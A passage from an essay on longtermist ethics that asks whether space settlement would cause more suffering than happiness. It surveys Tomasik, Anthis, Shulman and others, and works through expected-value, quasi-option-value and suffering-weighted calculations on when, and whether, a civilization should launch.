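The treatment of farm animals suggests that the effects would lean towards harm. Breeders have produced chickens that grow so fast that their joints may hurt for the last weeks of their lives, and confinement adds to their distress. Owners who care only about output have no reason to stop increasing it when a life ceases to be worth living. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that a little concern could make a large difference, because owners could probably remove most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity. That seems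 right as long as the owners know which of their tools can feel.

DiGiovanni imagines someone in 1921 who correctly foresees a century of moral progress and concludes that people will not cause much more suffering than before. The spread of factory farming would have proved this forecaster badly wrong. The example shows that harm can grow even as attitudes become kinder, when people gain power over beings they don't care about, though it doesn't show that the next century will go the same way.

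Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 percent that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. He reached this figure by judgment rather than calculation, after considering the ways settlers might reduce suffering and finding that most had an opposing mechanism at least as strong. He also argues that suffering would probably increase even if every reachable planet already had suffering animals and the settlers were committed to helping them, because settlers could harness far more of each star's energy than living things do and would use it to run far more minds.

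Tomasik's 70 percent figure leaves out happiness, so it isn't the probability that the future is worse than nothing. He and the optimists could both be right.

### If good is complicated and bad is simple

Many people who write about the far future think that a good world needs several things, such as pleasure, freedom, friendship and variety. DiGiovanni argues that this view undermines the optimism many of them share. A world with only intense pain is already terrible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared it with a world of intense, mindless pleasure, which he thought might be better than nothing but surely not very good.

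If a valuable life needs five ingredients, and careless settlers have an independent 50% chance of supplying each one, only one society in 32 would supply all five. Any of the other 31 might still contain suffering, with little of value to offset it. People trying to do good would also achieve less, since they could miss an ingredient, while neglect is enough to cause suffering.

A hedonist can reject this argument because she thinks mindless pleasure is as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity. Someone who rejects hedonism will find that harder, and can't rely on easily produced artificial bliss to outweigh the harm. Optimists who think value is complex therefore need to expect settlers to aim at the right combination of goods and achieve most of it. DiGiovanni doubts that more reflection will ensure this. He grants that future people will probably be better informed than we are,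 but thinks this alone does not make their world good. Any culture that survives and spreads is likely to favour having more life, and may find it hard to recognise that some lives are not worth creating.

### Anthis's survey

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) listed six broad arguments for a positive future, six for a negative one, and eleven considerations that could point either way. Many of them form pairs that draw on the same facts. Factory farming, for example, can count as unintended harm, which is consistent with people having mostly good intentions, or as intended harm, because people could end it and choose not to.

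Another of his pairs concerns whether the beings who can suffer will also be able to protect themselves. People who can leave a bad job or vote against a cruel law have some control over how their lives go. Chickens have none, and small digital minds might have none either. If most future feeling beings can act for themselves, their lives can go fairly well without anyone else being especially kind, but if most are property, how their lives go depends entirely on their owners. Knowing which is more likely seems more informative than a general forecast of moral progress, because past progress has mainly helped people who could at least argue and organise on their own behalf.

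Anthis also doubts that wealth guarantees happiness. In an American survey that has run since 1972, reported happiness barely changed apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the country became much richer. He acknowledges that people who stop getting happier may still have good lives, so this evidence lowers the likely value of good futures more than it supports expecting negative ones.

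Anthis scored each argument by how strongly it pointed one way or the other, combined the scores by several methods, and did the same with other people's estimates. About 30 percent of the resulting estimates of the future's expected value were highly negative, 40 percent weakly negative, 30 percent weakly positive, and almost none highly positive. These percentages are shares of the combined opinions, not probabilities that the future will turn out badly. Anthis warns that his arguments overlap, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, and advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

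His survey gives good reason to doubt that a settled universe would be wonderful by default. It is much weaker evidence that the universe would be worse than an empty one, because most of the results are so close to zero that a modest change in the scores would change their sign.

### Convergence, trade and threats

Forethought's 2025 series *Better Futures*, which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, separates the chance that civilization avoids a future worth about zero from the share of attainable value it achieves if it does. Suppose the chance is 99 percent and the share is 1 percent. Raising the chance to 100 percent would add 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the expected value. Raising the share to 100 percent instead would add 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, which is almost 10,000 times as much.

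An average of this kind does not show how much of the shortfall comes from negative futures. Every surviving civilization might achieve 10 percent of what was possible, or 55 percent of them might reach a value of 1 and 45 percent a value of −1. The average is 0.1 in both cases, but only the second includes futures worse than an empty universe.

Later societies could avoid such outcomes by converging on good values. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would find the right values and also act on them. They see more hope in trade between groups that want different things. Suppose two groups each own half the galaxies. One wants splendid estates near home, and the other wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first can give up almost all its distant galaxies in return for a few nearby ones. Nearly all the galaxies are then used to produce happiness, even though the group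 that wanted this started with only half of them.

Trade should work well to prevent harm done for convenience. If a producer saves 1 percent of his costs by using minds that suffer, a compassionate group can offer him slightly more than that to switch. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that conservationists and people who worry about wild animals' welfare are not strictly opposed either, since it may be possible to preserve an ecosystem while improving its animals' lives. Tomasik recommends compromise on space expansion too, because he thinks people who want to reduce suffering have little chance of stopping expansion and would do better to accept it in return for safeguards.

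None of this lets the victims bargain for themselves. A digital mind that owns nothing has nothing to offer, so someone else has to care enough to give something up for it. DiGiovanni adds that, according to game theory, even rational parties sometimes fail to agree on bargains that would benefit them all.

Trade can also encourage threats against people who would make concessions to prevent suffering. One commenter on Shulman's essay about pain and pleasure argued that such threats link the best futures with the worst, because when powerful groups want to produce great happiness, their rivals have a reason to threaten great suffering. Another commenter asked why promises of extreme pleasure shouldn't be equally common. One reason is that someone who makes a promise has to deliver if the other side accepts, while someone who makes a threat has to act only if the other side refuses, so a successful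 threat uses almost no resources.

Anthis suggests that groups could commit in advance to ignoring threats, and that those who make threats may rarely need to carry them out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect little spending on extortion, because it leaves everyone worse off. But Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of the expected benefit of trade. The suffering would be deliberate and as intense as possible, so a small share of resources might do a lot of harm, depending on how much harm each unit of resources can produce.

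### Are pain and pleasure equally cheap?

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagined computers built to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and others built to produce as much pain as possible. He called the first hedonium and the second dolorium. Civilizations that devoted even a modest part of a galaxy to either would dwarf everything that humans and animals on Earth have ever felt. So for someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, the value of settlement is roughly

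V = G × H − B × D

where G is the energy spent on hedonium, H is the pleasure each unit of that energy yields, B is the energy spent on dolorium, and D is the pain each unit yields. The total is negative whenever D/H is larger than G/B. If settlers spent 40 times as much on pleasure as on pain, pain would have to be more than 40 times as cheap to bring the total below zero. At DiGiovanni's 10 to 1, it would have to be more than ten times as cheap. People who give a unit of suffering extra moral weight reach that point sooner.

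The same ratio determines how bad the worst outcomes are. If the best future uses all its resources to produce pleasure and is worth 1, a future that uses them all to produce pain is worth −D/H. Few people expect anything so extreme. Suppose instead that punishers or extortionists use 1 percent of resources to produce pain, and everyone else builds things that feel nothing. That future would be worth −0.01 if the same resources could produce equal amounts of pain and pleasure, and −1 if they could produce 100 times as much pain as pleasure.

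Shulman assumes by default that pleasure and pain can be produced equally efficiently (H = D). Both may need links to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, and he sees no reason why these links should take more resources for one than for the other. If he is right, quite weak benevolence would be enough to make the future positive, and even a few selfish people turning themselves into hedonium would be enough.

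Human experience seems to contradict him. As Anthis notes, when people imagine the most intense pleasure and the most intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz, crediting Shulman, list several evolutionary reasons to expect this in animals. One deadly injury can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating can benefit it nearly as much. Animals also flee from pain and linger over pleasure, so pain usually has less time to affect what they learn and has to be stronger. And an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else, so boredom and fullness evolved to cut pleasure short. Pain needs fewer such safeguards, since an animal can't easily learn to switch it off.

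None of these pressures would apply to a mind designed to feel a single thing as strongly as possible, so evolution is a poor guide to which feeling would be stronger in such a mind. It is a better guide for copies of animals or minds that compete to survive. Another comment on Shulman's essay suggested that competition would leave little room for either hedonium or dolorium, because neither helps its owner reproduce.

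The writer Gwern objected, also in the comments, that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so states of suffering might be easier to reach and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage and pleasure to healthy functioning, but that a designer need not do the same. His answer works well for bare sensations, but less well if a happy mind must also know the truth about its surroundings. Someone would then have to make those surroundings good, which takes more resources than making one mind feel content.

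Knutsson (2017) accepts that designed minds could feel more pleasure and more pain than any human, but disputes Shulman's view of the relative efficiency of pleasure and pain. The case for equal efficiency is thin, since it rests mainly on the lack of any known reason for a difference. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses a possible reason in its *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*: the view that motivation is mostly an effort to satisfy bothersome needs. If that view is right, the best possible state may be complete contentment, with no pleasure beyond it to match the worst pain.

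Tools raise a different problem, because their makers want work from them. Suppose a robot collects 7, 8 or 10 crates a day, and its owner needs to reward better days more. The owner could give it 7, 8 and 10 units of pleasure, or 0, 1 and 3. The owner could also give it one unit of pain for the worst day, nothing for the middle one and two units of pleasure for the best. All three schemes give the same differences between days, but the total amount of feeling across the three days falls from 25 units to 4 and then to 3. If stronger feelings use more energy, the robot that uses the least energy suffers sometimes. This doesn't make its life bad overall, and a kind owner could use a little more energy to remove the pain.

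It is still unknown whether a mind can run entirely on differences between good states, which some writers call gradients of bliss. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, discusses the question without settling it, and adds that even if such a design worked, future machines would probably not choose it out of kindness.

### What could change the estimates

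Some of these disagreements are factual. It would be encouraging if people abandoned factory farming once good substitutes were cheap, and more encouraging if they did so while factory-farmed products were still cheaper. Laws that protected digital minds before those minds could lobby for themselves would also be a good sign. Anthis expects to learn most from research on cooperation, digital minds and how people extend moral concern, and from detailed scenarios of the future. To estimate how large the negative outcomes could be, it would be most useful to learn what makes pain and pleasure intense, and whether a machine can learn just as well without suffering.

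People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the future was good. Anthis doubts that there is a natural unit for comparing happiness with suffering. Shulman thinks neuron counts and people's choices could provide a rough one, but accepts that some people will still care more about pain than pleasure. He suspects that this imbalance would shrink if they had experienced pleasures as extreme as the worst pains, though nobody can test that yet.

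An illustration from Brauner and Grosse-Holz shows how much depends on the moral question. They made up the numbers, which are in arbitrary units, not on the scale from 0 to 1. The good settlers have the values we would reach after ideal reflection.

| | Indifferent settlers | Good settlers |
|---|---|---|
| View that gives priority to preventing what is bad | −100 | −10 |
| View that also values creating what is good | −5 | 100 |

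With good settlers, changing only the moral view lowers the future's value from 100 to −10. With indifferent settlers, the future's value is negative on both views, but twenty times worse on one than on the other.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then suppose that settlers can decide not to expand. Good settlers who discovered that the first view was correct would stay home, and the −10 would become 0. Indifferent settlers would go anyway, so the −100 would remain. In this example, a period of reflection removes the smaller loss but reduces the larger one only if it also changes what indifferent people want or keeps them from launching.

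## The expected-value calculation when outcomes can be negative

A civilization can't know which future a launch would bring about, but it can compare the expected values of launching and waiting. To find the expected value of each option, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a chooser is risk-neutral, meaning she ranks options only by expected value, and she gives equal weight to happiness and suffering of equal intensity. If waiting has the higher expected value even for her, the reason can't be a special fear of disaster or a special concern for suffering.

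### A worked example

Suppose that launching today would lead to the best attainable future, worth 1, with a probability of 0.3, to a future worth 0 with a probability of 0.6, and to a future worth −1 with a probability of 0.1. These figures are an illustration, and other figures would be just as defensible. A future worth 0 could be one of failed expeditions or of unfeeling machines. The expected value of launching is

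0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2

Now suppose the civilization waits a million years and uses the time to reflect, which halves the chance of the bad future to 0.05. The chance of the best future stays at 0.3, and the chance of a future worth 0 rises to 0.65. Assume for now that nothing else goes wrong during the wait. By Ord's figures, 99.98 percent of the reachable galaxies remain. Good and bad futures both shrink in proportion, so the expected value of waiting is

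0.9998 × (0.3 − 0.05) ≈ 0.25

The wait adds 0.05 through better values and takes away 0.00005 through lost galaxies, which is a thousandth as much.

A much smaller improvement would also repay the wait. Let p be the chance of the best future, b the chance of the bad one, and L the distance of the bad one below zero, so that launching now is worth v = p − bL. As before, c is the share of galaxies lost, and a wait is worthwhile if it adds more than cv / (1 − c) to the expected value. Reducing b by an amount r adds rL, so waiting does better when

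r > cv / ((1 − c)L)

In the example, v is 0.2, c is 1/5,000 and L is 1, so r has to exceed about 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. The chance of the bad future needs to fall only from 10 percent to 9.996 percent. For a wait of 1,000 years, a fall of 1 in 25 million is enough.

The milder the bad future, the more its probability must fall to offset the loss from waiting. If the bad future were worth −0.01 instead of −1, its probability would have to fall by about 0.6 percentage points to offset a million-year wait. If it were worth −0.0006, the civilization would have to eliminate the risk entirely to offset the same wait.

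A long wait could also make good futures less likely, for instance by making people too timid to launch at all. If the chance of the best future fell from 0.3 to 0.25 while the chance of the bad one fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected value would be back at 0.2, with no gain to offset the galaxies lost during the wait. If the bad future has a value of −1, lowering its probability by one percentage point makes up for a drop of at most one point in the probability of the best future, or at most ten points if its value is −10.

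### The same example without negative outcomes

If the worst future is worth 0 instead of −1, launching now is worth 0.3. The wait described above then has no benefit, because it only replaces some futures worth 0 with others worth 0. It also loses 0.00006 of value in lost galaxies.

But reflection that prevents grave mistakes would probably also turn some failures into successes. Suppose it raised the chance of the best future by the five percentage points instead. Waiting would then be worth 0.9998 × 0.35, or about 0.35, compared with 0.3 for launching now. An increase of only 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000, in the chance of the best future would make up for the million-year delay. The case for waiting is therefore strong even when no future is worse than nothing, provided that reflection makes good futures at least slightly more likely.

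When the bad future is again valued at −1, moving five percentage points of probability from it to the best future raises the expected value from 0.2 to about 0.3. The gain is twice as large as before because each point now moves from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. A shift of 1 in 50,000 is now enough to break even, but this lower threshold is unlikely to change the decision for someone who was already willing to wait for an improvement of 1 in 17,000.

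### When launching has a negative expected value

Negative outcomes matter more when they are bad enough to make the expected value negative. If the negative outcome is worth −10 instead of −1, launching now is worth 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Launching after the same million-year wait, which halves the danger, is worth about 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Never launching is worth 0, which is better than either.

The loss from delay is c × v, a fraction c of the expected value v of launching, so it becomes a gain when v is negative. If the civilization waited a million years, learned nothing and launched anyway, the expected value would be −0.69986 instead of −0.7, because 0.02 percent of the galaxies would have moved out of its reach.

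When v is negative, the civilization would do better not to launch at all than to launch late, so it has to decide whether to go as well as when. If every possible future were worth at least 0, launching couldn't be worse than staying home, and the civilization would only have to choose the timing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the same is true of irreversible investments in general, where being free never to invest has a value of its own only if the project's expected value is negative.

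The figure of −0.2 also understates the value of waiting, because a civilization that waits doesn't have to launch afterwards. Suppose the million years of reflection end in broad agreement with probability 0.8 and in unresolved dispute with probability 0.2. The chance of the bad future is 0.01 if people agree and 0.21 if they don't. The average is still 0.05, so launching regardless is still worth −0.2. But launching after agreement is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while launching after a dispute is worth 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. A civilization that launches only if people agree can therefore expect 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, minus a trivial amount for the galaxies lost by waiting. That is better than launching now or never launching.

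The option to cancel also removes the unpleasant implication that a disaster that killed everyone before launch would raise the expected value. Such a disaster would raise it from −0.2 to 0 if the civilization had to launch after waiting, but would lower it from 0.16 to 0 if the civilization could cancel, not counting the harm to the people who die.

### Quasi-option value

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping an irreversible choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible land development whose later costs were still unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a highway around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. A conventional analyst replaces every uncertain cost and benefit with its expected value and picks the option with the highest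 total. Henry proved that analysts who do this choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

They go wrong because they decide as if they would never learn anything more. Arrow and Fisher called the amount they leave out quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. For a launch of uncertain value X, with staying home worth 0, it becomes

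quasi-option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. To get E[max(X, 0)], the civilization first finds out what X is and then makes the better choice. To get max(E[X], 0), it makes the better choice on its present estimate. Fisher proves that the difference is never negative. Someone who learns more can always do what she would have done anyway, so knowing more can't make her choice worse on average. The proof doesn't require any aversion to risk. (Economists also use "option value" for a different quantity, which does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.)

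In the base example, suppose that waiting doesn't change the civilization's values but reveals exactly which future they would lead to. The civilization launches if that future is worth 1, cancels if it is worth −1, and has no preference if it is worth 0. Its expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the information is worth 0.1. The whole gain comes from cancelling the bad future, which had a value of −1 and a probability of 0.1, because the civilization would have launched anyway if it had not learned which future to expect.

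If a civilization's values are fixed, perfect information about where they lead is worth something only if some possible futures are worse than an empty universe, which is valued at 0. Otherwise, nothing the civilization learned could make staying home better than expanding. Improving the values, however, can make a wait worthwhile even if every future is worth at least 0.

The table compares the options for three versions of the worst future, ignoring the 0.02 percent of galaxies lost.

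| Value of the worst future | Launch now | Halve its probability, then launch regardless | Learn exactly which future would result, then choose | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −10 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the worst future is worth −10, perfect information is worth 0.3. Without it, the civilization would stay home on its present estimate, so the gain comes instead from the good futures it would otherwise have missed. In this example, quasi-option value is always the smaller of bL, the expected harm from launching, and p, the expected good. It rises as the worst future gets worse, until that future is worth −3 and launching is exactly as good as staying home, and then stays at 0.3.

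Real information would be less reliable. Suppose that after the wait a review identifies 80 percent of bad futures but wrongly rejects 10 percent of the best ones. A civilization that follows the review can expect 0.27 − 0.02 = 0.25 in the base example, still better than launching now. If the review wrongly rejected 30 percent of the best futures, following it would be worth only 0.19. The civilization would then do better to ignore the review and launch, and the review would add no value.

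These gains also depend on whether the people who control the ships after the wait would act on what they had learned. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's indifferent settlers would launch no matter what they learned, so waiting would have no quasi-option value for them.

Quasi-option value is a gain from waiting, not the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that another economist had confused the two. In the base example, perfect information after a million years is worth 0.09998, allowing for the lost galaxies. Delaying the launch loses 0.00004, so the net benefit is 0.09994. Here the difference is negligible, but a firm that gives up a year's profits to learn very little might do better to invest at once. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. They thought irreversibility reduced the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh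 against its costs in the usual way.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes a similar comparison for a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. If farming might turn out to be more valuable, waiting is better than committing permanently to preserve the forest, because waiting also preserves it in the meantime. Likewise, a civilization that waits before launching is no worse off than one that has renounced space forever, if it can trust itself to cancel when it should. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, the decision to expand into space probably depends more on how bad the worst futures are than on refining how we count the value of learning.

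### Why only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, reached a more general result while trying to explain why business investment fluctuates so much. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, considers a firm that can build a factory now or later but can never recover the cost. Construction gets more expensive while the firm waits, but it also learns more about how profitable the factory would be. He showed that the firm should build at once only if

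cost of delay > probability that building now proves a mistake × average size of the mistake

The rule doesn't depend on how good the good news might be. Two projects with the same cost of delay and the same possible disappointments call for the same decision, even if only one has a chance of making a fortune. This became known as the bad news principle.

Fisher and Hanemann's model of land development shows why the size of a possible future gain does not affect the choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose development brings a guaranteed benefit A this year and, next year, either a gain K with probability q or a loss M. Developing now has an expected value of A + qK − (1 − q)M. An owner who waits can develop next year if the news is good and leave the land alone if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of qK. Since qK appears in both expected values, it cancels, and the owner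 should develop now only if A is greater than (1 − q)M.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extends the result to a firm whose profits can rise or fall in every period. A firm that enters a market now and one that waits for better conditions both collect the profits once conditions improve, so they differ only in what happens before then. Regulations that reduce only very high profits can therefore make a project less valuable without changing the point at which a firm should enter.

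The principle needs a small change before it applies to a launch. Bernanke's firm pays the same price for delay however well the factory does, whereas a civilization that delays loses a fixed share of whatever good it would have achieved. If it will have perfect information at the end of the wait, launching is worth p − bL and waiting is worth (1 − c)p. It should therefore launch now only if

cp > bL

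In the base example, cp is 0.00006 and bL is 0.1, which is about 1,700 times as large. Good futures affect the calculation only through the tiny fraction of them that a delay would lose.

This can hold even if a launch is partly reversible. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, though people often treat it as all or nothing. Suppose settlers had a 90 percent chance of noticing a future worth −1 and bringing it back up to 0. The expected harm from launching would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, which is still more than 160 times the cost of delay. Launching at once would be the better choice only if that chance were above 99.94 percent. This threshold would be lower if the information available at the end of the wait were worse.

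Bernanke also warned that expected value alone is a poor guide to irreversible commitments. Suppose a launch had one chance in a thousand of producing the best future and otherwise produced a future worth 0. If waiting wouldn't improve those odds, the civilization should launch at once, even though the expected value is only 0.001, because it has no bad outcome to avoid. It should postpone the launch in the base example, even though that launch's expected value is 200 times as high. The argument doesn't depend on disliking risk, since Bernanke found that greater uncertainty about bad outcomes encourages even people who enjoy taking risks to wait.

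His principle compares waiting only with acting now. For a civilization whose worst future has a value of −10, perfect information is worth 1.0 more than an immediate launch, and the whole difference comes from avoiding that future. But a civilization with those prospects shouldn't launch immediately, so the real alternative to waiting is to stay home. Compared with staying home, waiting is worthwhile only because the civilization might learn that expansion would go well.

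### When a civilization can learn only by launching

In the calculation so far, the civilization can learn without launching anything, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, people find out what they need to know only by developing, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells to see whether a field is worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development, but Fisher and Hanemann think it is uncommon in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down.

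Much of what a civilization would want to know before expanding can be studied at home, including ethics, consciousness and the design of trustworthy machines. But it may have to settle other worlds to find out how people's values change over many generations, far from where they started.

The necessary size of a trial launch depends on how quickly the civilization stops learning from further settlements. If it could learn nearly as much from ten nearby stars as from ten billion galaxies, a small trial would be enough. Apart from the information it provides, a partial launch has no advantage for a risk-neutral chooser. A launch to half the galaxies has half the expected value of a launch to all of them, so she should make the full launch if it is worth making and otherwise stay home. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some standard results need modification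 when a developer can choose any level of development between none and full.

### When to stop waiting

MichaelA argues that delay makes sense only if people expect to decide with better information later or expect the action itself to become more valuable. Both kinds of improvement eventually slow down, and a civilization that waited forever would miss the good futures as well as the bad ones.

To decide whether to wait one more year, let v be the expected value of launching now, and let Δ (delta) be the improvement that another year would bring. Let λ (lambda) be the share of galaxies lost per year, about one in 5 billion, and h the chance that the civilization dies out during the year and leaves a future worth 0. If v is positive, another year is worthwhile when

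(1 − λ)(1 − h)(v + Δ) > v

Since λ and h are small, this is very nearly

Δ > (λ + h)v

The civilization should launch once the yearly improvement no longer exceeds the yearly losses. While v is negative, it gives up nothing by staying home, so it should keep waiting as long as a launch might become worthwhile.

If v is 0.2 and the civilization is perfectly safe, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it improves the expected value by one part in 25 billion. If the civilization has a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the required improvement rises to one part in 50,000. With that annual risk, it would have practically no chance of surviving a million years. The million-year wait in the base example therefore makes sense only for a civilization that has made itself almost perfectly safe.

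A more realistic wait would end when learning had slowed down enough. Suppose that every 1,000 years of reflection halves whatever chance of the bad future remains, starting from 0.1, and that the chance of the best future stays at 0.3. The rule then gives these waiting times:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Bad future worth −1 | Bad future worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,100 years | 23,500 years |
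| 1 in 1 million | 7,900 years | 11,200 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,400 years | 4,700 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | Launch at once | 2,500 years |

If the loss of galaxies were the only reason to stop waiting, the civilization should wait about 20,000 years, by which time it would have lost about one part in 250,000 of them. For a safe civilization, making the bad future ten times as bad lengthens the wait by only a sixth, because so little risk of a bad future remains by then. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, the same change more than triples the wait. At 1 in 1,000 per year, it changes the best choice from leaving immediately to waiting 2,500 years. The civilization would have about an 8 percent chance of surviving that long, but any launch in the first 1,700 years would have a negative expected value.

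The waits would be shorter if the main danger were worse than extinction. Suppose h is the yearly chance that a brutal regime seizes power and launches, producing a future worth −1. The yearly improvement must then exceed h(v + 1), plus the usual small amount for lost galaxies. When v is 0.2, h(v + 1) is six times the improvement needed to offset an equal chance of extinction.

Comparing a launch this year with a launch next year works only if learning slows down steadily. A civilization running a 50-year study of machine consciousness might learn nothing useful until the final year, so it would be foolish to launch after the first year just because that year brought no improvement. If discoveries come in bursts, the civilization has to compare launching now with launching at every later date, and wait if any of those dates offers a higher expected value.

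## Giving suffering more weight than happiness

The calculation above gave equal weight to happiness and suffering of equal intensity. Many people think suffering matters more, and some think that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for the worst suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) calls these views suffering-focused ethics and notes that most of them allow for other values.

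The utilitarian members of the family differ over how much suffering happiness can outweigh. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), rejects all of them but gives a useful list:

| View | What happiness can do |
|---|---|
| Weak negative utilitarianism | Enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more |
| Lexical threshold | Happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but nothing can outweigh suffering beyond a certain point |
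| Lexical | Happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering |
| Absolute | Happiness doesn't count |

On its own, the term "negative utilitarianism" usually means the absolute version. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally may still spend most of her effort on relieving suffering, because that is often the most efficient way to do good. Ord thinks this is reasonable.

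### Two ratios

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) uses separate numbers for the moral question of how much weight suffering deserves and the empirical question of how much of it the future will contain. A person's N-ratio (N for normative) is how many times more important she thinks it is to reduce what is bad than to increase what is good. Her E-ratio (E for expected) is how many times more good than bad she expects in the future. Someone with an N-ratio of 100 and an E-ratio of 1,000 thinks the future is well worth having. If her E-ratio fell to 10, she would think the future worse than nothing, even though her values had not changed.

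To estimate a person's N-ratio, Althaus would ask them to imagine a world where 100 people suffer extremely and X other people, all kind and intelligent, live in a utopia free of involuntary suffering. The person then gives the smallest X for which they would create this world. An answer of 10,000 means they want 100 flourishing lives for every terrible one. If they would refuse no matter how large X is, they hold a threshold view, at least about suffering of that kind.

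Althaus acknowledges several weaknesses in this method. People may answer differently if the question is about preserving the world instead of creating it. One person might demand many years of flourishing for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for a single good hour, so she has no single ratio. There are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, and many people's answers would change over years or even weeks. He proposed giving a few hundred people about thirty such dilemmas to see whether those who gave high numbers in some also did so in the rest. Even if people's numbers are made up, he argues, that is often better than making up the whole decision.

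The answers also combine how intense people think suffering is with how much weight they give it. A person who wants 100 good lives for each terrible one may think that the suffering is 100 times as intense as the happiness, or that it is equally intense but matters 100 times as much. The distinction between intensity and weight doesn't affect a decision about launching, because the calculation uses only their product.

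### The weights at which the decision changes

In the base example, a launch today has a 0.3 chance of the best future and a 0.1 chance of a future worth −1, and a million years of reflection halves the second figure. Let w be the weight on the bad future. Leaving aside the 0.02 percent of galaxies lost, the expected values are

launch now: 0.3 − 0.1w

launch after the wait: 0.3 − 0.05w

Launching now is better than an empty future only if w is below 3, and launching after the wait is better only if w is below 6. These thresholds are the E-ratios before and after the wait, so the result matches Althaus's rule that we should launch only if the expected ratio exceeds the moral one. Gottlieb, who applies the two ratios to space settlement, thinks a weak negative utilitarianism is unlikely to affect the answer unless the E-ratio is very low. But when the E-ratio is 3, a weight of 4 is enough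 to make launching now worse than an empty future.

A civilization that waits can also cancel its expansion. The table's fourth column uses the earlier case in which reflection has a 0.8 probability of ending in broad agreement and a 0.2 probability of ending in a dispute. The chance of the bad future is 0.01 after agreement and 0.21 after a dispute.

| Weight on the bad future | Launch now | Wait, then launch regardless | Wait, then launch only if people agree | Never launch |
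|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100 | −9.7 | −4.7 | −0.56 | 0 |

Launching now is never the best choice in this table. Even someone who gave suffering a hundredth of the weight of happiness would do better to wait. At a moderate weight on suffering, the best choice is to wait and then launch, and at a high weight it is never to launch. The weight above which never launching is best depends on how much the civilization learns. It is 6 if the civilization will launch whatever it finds, and 30 if it will launch only after agreement.

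A launch breaks even when the weight w equals the chance of the best future divided by the chance of the bad one. At a weight of 100, the chance of the bad future has to fall below 0.3 percent. If each 1,000 years of reflection halved that chance, reaching this threshold would take about 5,000 years, and reaching the threshold for a weight of one million would take only about 18,000. So even a very high weight doesn't permanently rule out expansion if the risk keeps falling. If the risk never fell below 1 percent, anyone with a weight above 30 should want the civilization never to expand.

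These limits are probably too generous, because the weight should apply to the suffering inside every future, not just to futures that are bad overall. Suppose the bad future contains 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, and the best future contains 1.01 units of happiness and 0.01 of suffering. At equal weights they are worth −1 and 1, as before, but the limits fall from 3 and 6 to about 2 and 3.4. Any future whose happiness and suffering cancel out at equal weights also becomes negative once w exceeds 1.

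### Why suffering might matter more

Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal" and that there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. Ord replies that Popper's example compares a badly off person with a well-off one, so the intuition may be about helping the worse off. He tests this by asking whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Many people would probably choose to help the wretched person. But a civilization that gave priority to the worst off would still put extra weight on the miserable lives a launch might create, so w stays above 1 even if Ord is right.

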